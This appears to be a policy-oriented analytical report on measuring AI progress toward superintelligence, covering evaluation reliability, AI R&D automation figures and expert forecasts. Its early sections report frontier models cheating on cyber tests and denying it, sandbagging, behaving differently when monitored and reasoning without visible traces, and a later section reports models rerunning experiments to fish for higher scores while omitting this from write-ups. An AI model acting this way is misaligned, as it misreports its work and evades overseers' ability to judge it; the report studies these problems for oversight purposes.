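Evaluators also have to examine what a model did before they treat a success as proof of ability, because models cheat. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). One test was unsolvable because AISI had misconfigured it, and the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. The test's designers could have mistaken an honest failure for a lack of skill, or recorded successful cheating as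 a pass.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Testers worry most about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because it could make a dangerous model look weak. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to, including downloadable models several generations behind the frontier. To check whether models also do it without instructions, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

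By the same arithmetic as before, finding no cases in 2,700 records would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.11%. But that bound covers only sandbagging that a model writes about and the monitor catches. If the monitor misses half of the cases, the bound doubles. If a model can decide to underperform without writing anything down, the search gives no upper bound on how often that happens.

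Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers rely on this text to understand a result, but it is becoming less informative. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some weakened faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

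In one test, the institute had models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about six minutes. A clean written record is therefore weaker evidence of honest effort than it was in 2025, although the result doesn't show that any model has silently planned to fail a test. 凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

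Evaluation awareness mainly weakens negative results, which were already the weaker evidence, because a model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform. It does little to weaken a positive result, since a model that knows it is being tested and still takes over the network has shown that it can. The problem will probably grow as models become better at recognizing tests. An agency could limit the harm by publishing, with each negative result, how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability and whether the model showed any sign of knowing it was being tested, but it could not honestly estimate how much sandbagging went undetected.

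To tell Congress that a system is still far from superintelligence, officials would have to point to important things it can't do, and these tests provide the weakest support for that kind of finding.

### Danger and general capability

AISI considers it plausible that current trends will lead to AGI in the coming years, but it warns that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast". The tests cover a few domains, which the institute chose because a mistake there could be catastrophic. Dangerous-capability evaluations don't cover accounting or architecture, so even a model that passed every test might be poor at most of the work that people do. AISI's highest difficulty level for cyber tasks covers work that needs an expert with ten years' experience, so the scale doesn't extend beyond human experts. Two models also solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, so it can no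 longer show whether their successors are better.

A developer can also deliberately change a model's score in one domain. Moonshot did so in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. The company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It wanted to limit misuse while keeping the model's general programming skill. On Moonshot's in-house test of attacking real software flaws, a version trained with the cybersecurity material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

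Moonshot reports that the rival model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved Kimi from ahead of its rival to behind it. An agency that ranked models' general capability by their hacking scores would have marked Kimi down for a choice its developer made about training data. Yet the released model had improved at ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that scores on a company benchmark of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. The model also beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, by 65.7% to 58.2%.

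Moonshot had a good reason to lower the score. Another company might lower its score to stay under a legal threshold, and an agency couldn't tell the motive from the score alone.

But the released version kept most of the improvement over the older K3, which had solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks. The uncut version improved on that by 57.2 points and the released version by 47.7, or 83% as much. Most of the new hacking skill seems to have come with the general programming ability that Moonshot was trying to preserve. The hacking score was therefore a fair indicator of general progress between the two generations, when it more than doubled, but it was misleading for a comparison with a rival that scored within five points.

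There is a good case for treating tests of AI research ability as the most relevant early warnings of superintelligence. AISI's autonomy tests include simplified AI research as well as self-replication. An AI system that could do AI research might help build a better successor, which could then do more of the research. Progress in AI research could therefore speed up progress in all other domains, which isn't true of hacking or virology. Such a system could also matter before its release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development.

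A company that uses its models for its own AI research would also be more reluctant to train away research skill than hacking skill. But it could remove the skill from its public model and keep it in its internal one, so an agency that tested only the public model would miss the ability it most needed to know about.

Self-replication is weaker evidence of general capability. Simple computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s without any intelligence. A model that obtained its own money and computing power would be doing something much harder. That would be a serious warning about control, but the model might still be mediocre at science or law.

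The AI-research tests are also limited because AISI simplified them. Test designers favor tasks with a clear goal and a result they can check, but researchers spend much of their time deciding which questions are worth asking. A model could do very well on AI-research tasks in a sandbox and still do little to speed up research at the company that built it. To find out how much the models contribute, an agency would have to examine the company's own research and measure how much of it they are doing.

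## Measures of how far AI research is automated

Many forecasters treat AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do themselves, as the best early sign of superintelligence. If AI speeds up its own development, superintelligence could arrive within months even when trend lines suggest it is years away. The leading AI companies are trying to automate their research fully. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who estimate that this will happen by 2028.

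### When progress would feed on itself

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a given set of chips can do. Research raises it, for example by finding better training methods. If AI systems running on those same chips did the research, a gain in efficiency would have the same effect as hiring more researchers.

Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. It speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) more than doubles software efficiency.

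Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and cumulative research first doubles in 12 months. The next doubling takes twice as much research, because the total is now twice as large. If efficiency doubled twice in the first period, the chips now do research four times as fast, and the second doubling takes only six months. If efficiency rose by just half a doubling, or 1.41 times, the second doubling takes 17 months. (For simplicity, the efficiency gain arrives all at once at the end of each period.)

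| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

In the bottom row, the periods add up to less than 24 months however many doublings there are. Efficiency can't rise without limit, so the process would eventually stop, but the systems might be far beyond human ability by then.

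Estimates of the crucial number, how many times efficiency doubles per doubling of research, are rough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, uses a growth equation in which this number is 1/β, where β reflects how quickly improvements become harder to find. Kwa puts β between 0.3 and 1, so the number is between 1 and 3.3. Nearly all of that range meets the condition, but Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses".

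The main objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. A thousand AI researchers sharing the chips of ten would spend much of their time waiting. In a later note, Kwa (2026) cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

R&D speedup = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With a hundred times the labor and no more chips, research would go about 13 times as fast (100^0.55). The feedback condition also becomes stricter, because each doubling of research would have to yield at least 1.8 (1/0.55) doublings of efficiency. Kwa's earlier model gives labor even less weight. With the most favorable weight that model allows, each doubling of research would have to yield more than 2.9 doublings of efficiency, which is near the top of Kwa's range. Under most of Kwa's guesses, then, AI researchers limited to a fixed set of chips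 would make slower and slower progress.

But companies keep buying chips, and Kwa says compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, that would multiply the speed of research by 1.6 each year with no extra labor. Better software also lets some experiments use less compute. AI progress could therefore become much faster than it is now without ever meeting the feedback condition.

It is hard to tell from a company's output whether labor or compute is the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The increase coincided with both wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and a larger supply of compute, and either could explain it.

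### Converting a share of the work into a speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 26 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 2.6 days and the rest still takes 74, so the project takes 76.6 days and goes 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI makes 90 days' worth ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3. The general formula, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel processors inspired, is

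speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

The work that is not automated limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI instantly did 26% of a 100-day project, the other 74 days would remain, so the project could go at most 1.35 times as fast. At 90% the limit is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. A rise from 90% to 99% might therefore mean a tenfold increase in speed, and an agency that reported it only as nine percentage points could understate the change.

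The automated share also has to be measured in working time, but companies tend to count something easier, such as tasks. If AI takes over 26% of the tasks on a list, but those tasks account for only 5% of the hours, the speedup can't exceed about 1.05.

### How Anthropic gets its figures

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that its model Claude writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's securities filing in October put the share at over 90% for September. The company can measure this share fairly objectively, but it doesn't show who decided what to build or who checked the code. The share also has little room left to rise, so it will soon stop reflecting further progress.

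The amount of code has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated the effect on research. If researchers once spent half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that eight times the code makes each researcher about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, the company's research as a whole would then go about 1.8 (2.8^0.55) times as fast.

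Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of the assumptions, and Kwa lists several reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source programmers, those allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Researchers also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that charts a project's tasks, and these may add little to the research.

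The October filing suggests these doubts are justified. It reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures have different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard to believe that research became more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 covers more than coding. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company made the estimate. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the tasks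 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for full autonomy.

No category reached level 5. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. In that 26%, it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

The obvious weakness is that Claude is both investigator and judge. If it overrates its own contribution, the figure will be too high. Outsiders could test for this by having people re-rate a random sample of the tasks. A sample of 400 would estimate the share to within about four percentage points. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics.

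Claude may also have improved less than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If it was already doing almost enough in February to count as the leader on many tasks, a modest improvement could have moved all of them past the threshold at about the same time. An agency would learn more from the number of tasks at each level than from the number above a single level.

Companies also survey their staff. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed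 the questions.

METR's investigation at Anthropic came closest to measuring the speed of AI progress directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. They found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were advancing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

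The 80% figure is a judgment that outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have shown whether the figure is right.

The same investigation showed that a company's public wording can differ from its private estimate. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two, thought it more likely too high than too low, and considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but a legislator who read it would probably have imagined a smaller number. In its *Review of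 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Tests of whole research projects

Outside researchers have tried giving a model an entire project to carry out without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. The paper's method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

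On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its technique slowed training considerably, and adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15%. The model also seems to have drawn the technique from earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. If a company has to check every result carefully enough to catch this, its researchers save less time than the models' output suggests.

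Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. They still fell short of its result. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea, in addition to any difficulty in coming up with a good one.

The test used only one problem and compared AI with a success that human researchers had chosen to publish. Many people given the same problem and the same chips would fail too. Newer models have probably learned the answer, so each time Epoch repeats the test, it needs a discovery too recent to be in their training data.

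*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI agents on two research questions that had no single score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and full web access. The researchers who had submitted the papers then graded what the agent wrote.

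The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for practical matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. This surprised the research team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

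The agents' judgment was much worse. They began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats, but they needed to rethink the project.

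Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had previously argued that AGI is not a milestone, and they may have expected the agents to fail. But the team published the reviews, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

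### Why the figures and the tests disagree

The company figures cover people and AI working together, while the tests measure AI working without people. At Anthropic, a researcher can choose the question, notice that an experiment is too small, and have Claude redo it properly. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kirgis and colleagues found the same division.

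AI could nearly double the pace of research without being able to finish a project alone. If the pace at Anthropic has doubled and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast. The 26% of work that Claude leads can't explain this, because research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if that work took no time. But Claude also collaborates on roughly another 64%. Suppose that these percentages are shares of working time, and that AI makes the work it leads ten times faster and the work it collaborates on 1.5 times faster. A 100-day project then takes 2.6 + 42.7 + 10 = 55.3 days, a speedup of 1.8. The 1.5 is only an illustration, but it is modest for work in which AI takes a substantial part.

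The tests also differ in whether a computer can score the result. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose and test their own ideas. The models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. IFP calls this project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment among tasks with automatic scoring, because the agents could see whether each attempt had raised their score. Automatic scoring makes a large difference because it lets an agent make up for poor judgment by trying hundreds of things.

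Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If most progress comes from raising scores, agents whose research falls well short of conference standards could still speed up AI development enormously.

Research judgment may be improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People probably choose worst at difficult points, so the test may overstate Claude's judgment relative to theirs, but that wouldn't explain the improvement.

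If AI were already making research much faster everywhere, some sign of it might appear in public. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at seven long-running records of progress in algorithms, including the chess program Stockfish and how fast people can train a small language model. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although mathematical discovery and the search for software vulnerabilities did. This is some evidence against a general speedup, but weaker evidence about the leading companies, which keep their best methods secret.

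The code figures show that AI has taken over most of the programming at one company, but they are very weak evidence about pace. The 26% figure would be useful for tracking a trend if the method stayed the same and outsiders checked the ratings. The outside tests are evidence that the models of mid-2026, with ordinary tools, could not run a research project unaided, but not that AI has little effect on research. Their results will also go out of date as new models appear. To assess the pace, an agency would need access like METR's and more freedom to publish what it found.

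### The July letter and the 2032 projection

In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace development is a good response.

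The letter gives no specific evidence for any of the three claims, so IFP looked for some. It found empirical support for the first, though that claim is still uncertain. The other two rest more on qualitative argument, and IFP could not rule them out. IFP also doubts that automation would necessarily speed up progress, because improvements may be getting harder to find so quickly that even fully automated research would only keep progress on its current trend.

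The number of signatures is evidence that many people at the companies are worried, and some of them have seen models and results that the public hasn't. It is weaker evidence that full automation is close. Many AI company employees don't work on research, and those who do may be judging by the coding tasks where AI helps them most. IFP's support for the first claim has a similar weakness, because its evidence about research judgment comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiments.

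IFP also cites METR's estimate that AI will have automated over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. The estimate comes from an earlier note by Kwa, who spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up. Kwa guesses a range for each of the model's eight parameters, runs the model many times with values from those ranges, and takes the median date. The model assumes that the automated share of tasks is between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and then follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

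The date depends heavily on the steepness of that curve. Kwa guesses that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 50% to 99% would then take a factor of between about 1,000 and 240 million. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date and doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

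The projection rests on some cautious assumptions. It caps automation below 100% and leaves out the possibility that AI will develop better research judgment than people. Even so, nearly all of Kwa's runs show enormous efficiency gains by 2035. An agency could reduce the uncertainty about the curve with measurements Kwa suggests, such as repeating controlled studies of how much AI speeds people up, or giving older models the tasks that researchers now give the newest ones.

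## Expert surveys, forecasting contests and panels

Kwa's projection rests on one person's guesses about eight quantities. An agency could instead ask hundreds of people and combine their answers, or rely mainly on those whose past forecasts were accurate. Researchers have tried both methods for AI. The forecasts they collected in 2026 for the arrival of AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2050.

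### How the designs differ

The cheapest design is a one-off survey, in which researchers send the same questions to a large group and publish the combined answers. A survey can cover a whole field, but organizers rarely score the answers, so a quick guess counts as much as a careful analysis. Surveys can also show how little experts think they know. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts about AI in 2035, and almost all agreed that the future of frontier capabilities is highly uncertain (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

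In a tournament, organizers record each person's forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held one in 2022 on threats to humanity and describes it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions, and 38 now have known outcomes.

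Prediction platforms such as Metaculus leave a question open for months or years and let people change their forecasts as news comes in. This keeps the combined forecast current, but a specialized question may attract only a couple of dozen people.

In structured expert judgment, organizers test the experts before using their answers. Volcanologists and nuclear-safety analysts have used a version that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. Each expert answers perhaps 20 questions whose answers the organizers already know, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

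Cooke's method gives an expert a perfect calibration score of 1 if, across 20 questions, the truth falls above the expert's range once, below it once, and is evenly split around the middle estimates on the other 18. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, and the truth falls outside them eight times, four on each side, with the rest split evenly. A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about 0.6% of the time, so the second expert's score is 0.006. The method multiplies the calibration score by a score for precision, which stops experts from doing well by giving uselessly wide ranges. If both experts are equally precise, the first gets about 167 times as much weight.

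An agency could easily write test questions about chip sales or next year's benchmark scores, but it would then have to assume that people who know about those subjects also know about superintelligence.

### Scoring a forecast that missed

Tournament organizers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o:

(p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

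AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, so they score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Domain experts had given it 8.6% and score 0.84. Both groups were also surprised by how well language models did on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). The scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

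| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

One bad score proves little, because an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

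The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which is a weakness when forecasting rare events. A forecaster who had given Olympiad gold a 0.1% chance would have scored 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, despite thinking the event 23 times less likely. A logarithmic score, −ln(p) for an event that happens, separates the two forecasts much better, at 6.9 against 3.8.

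Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the formula either. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favors trend lines. Still, if an agency published a trend forecast beside its experts' forecast, Congress could eventually see whether the experts had been more accurate than the trend.

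Metaculus forecasters came much closer on a similar question. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) shows a median forecast of December 2025 from 21 forecasters. The companies reached gold level in July 2025 with unreleased models. The Metaculus forecasters had about two more years of news than the tournament's participants, so their success is better evidence for the value of updating forecasts than for the skill of Metaculus users.

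### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2022, its 738 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, with ChatGPT released in between, 2,778 respondents put the date at 2047, as Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2022 survey, so wording doesn't explain the 13-year change.

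A forecast that moves 13 years in response to one year's news was never very firm. Repeated moves in the same direction are also a warning sign, because forecasters who expect to shorten their estimates next year should shorten them now. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

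The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts and superforecasters every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The survey's strict definition of AGI required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

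The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress, and it has moved its dates both later and earlier. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. That spring he moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

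In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors forecast on November 10 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder than an automated coder, so their expectations changed by more than the dates suggest. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

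METR's investigation at Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. When they kept only that model's simulated futures with such a speedup, the median date for AI to replace the best researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

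Discarding the futures that don't match new evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, and it works well if the model is sound. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining futures may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion.

Other people revised their dates in the same month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) collects several revisions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many people remain skeptical. An agency shouldn't count all these revisions as separate evidence, because many were reactions to the same METR report, parts of which outsiders can't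 check.

Only six months earlier, LEAP's experts had given a date 23 years later than the AI Futures Project's. The difference between the milestones explains little of the gap, because Lifland and colleagues thought AI might well beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. But LEAP's experts answered before METR's investigation, and some may have changed their minds since.

| Forecasters | When | Milestone | Central date |
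|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | 2027 |

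### What a change of wording does

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey also estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for outperforming humans at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Respondents may have pictured a laboratory when they read "task" and a hospital or a courtroom when they read "occupation". An agency could move its headline date by decades by asking about occupations instead of tasks.

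LEAP's dates also depend on an easily missed condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The date by which the experts gave AGI a 50% chance overall is therefore around 2057, seven years later than the conditional date of 2050.

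In an earlier round, LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this figure as if it were the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after a critic objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share and the probability can differ widely. For example, a member who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

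Even when survey questions are worded perfectly, analysts have to turn the answers into a date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that AI Impacts' respondents each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%.

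### What national security officials expect

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service, and the rest were mostly academics and technical experts. The median respondent expected AGI in 2032 and superintelligence in 2038, although twenty respondents thought AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence.

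Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 63% of their respondents expected AGI by 2032. They invited 350 people, whom they found through professional networks and other participants' suggestions. People who expect AGI soon may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. Suppose that half of the 350 expected AGI by 2032. If 70 of those 175 people had responded, and only 41 of the other 175, the survey would still have shown 63%. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, had published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

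Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question. But LEAP's experts, surveyed the same spring, expected AGI 18 years later than the officials did. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the gap. Any agreement between officials and well-known forecasters is also weak confirmation if the officials have read the forecasts.

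Most respondents work on policy, and few are likely to have built a frontier model, so the survey is better evidence of what officials will plan for than of when superintelligence will arrive. Of the respondents, 39% were confident that there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, and 39% were skeptical. One respondent rejected the exercise, writing that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy".

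### Asking AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events better than the general public. On Metaculus they compete with active human forecasters and come close to the site's combined forecast, but professional forecasters still do better, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says AI forecasters are nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters and are improving rapidly.

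AI forecasters have improved quickly on ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues built to score them on a standard set of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year. In a podcast cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which so far looks closer to the truth.

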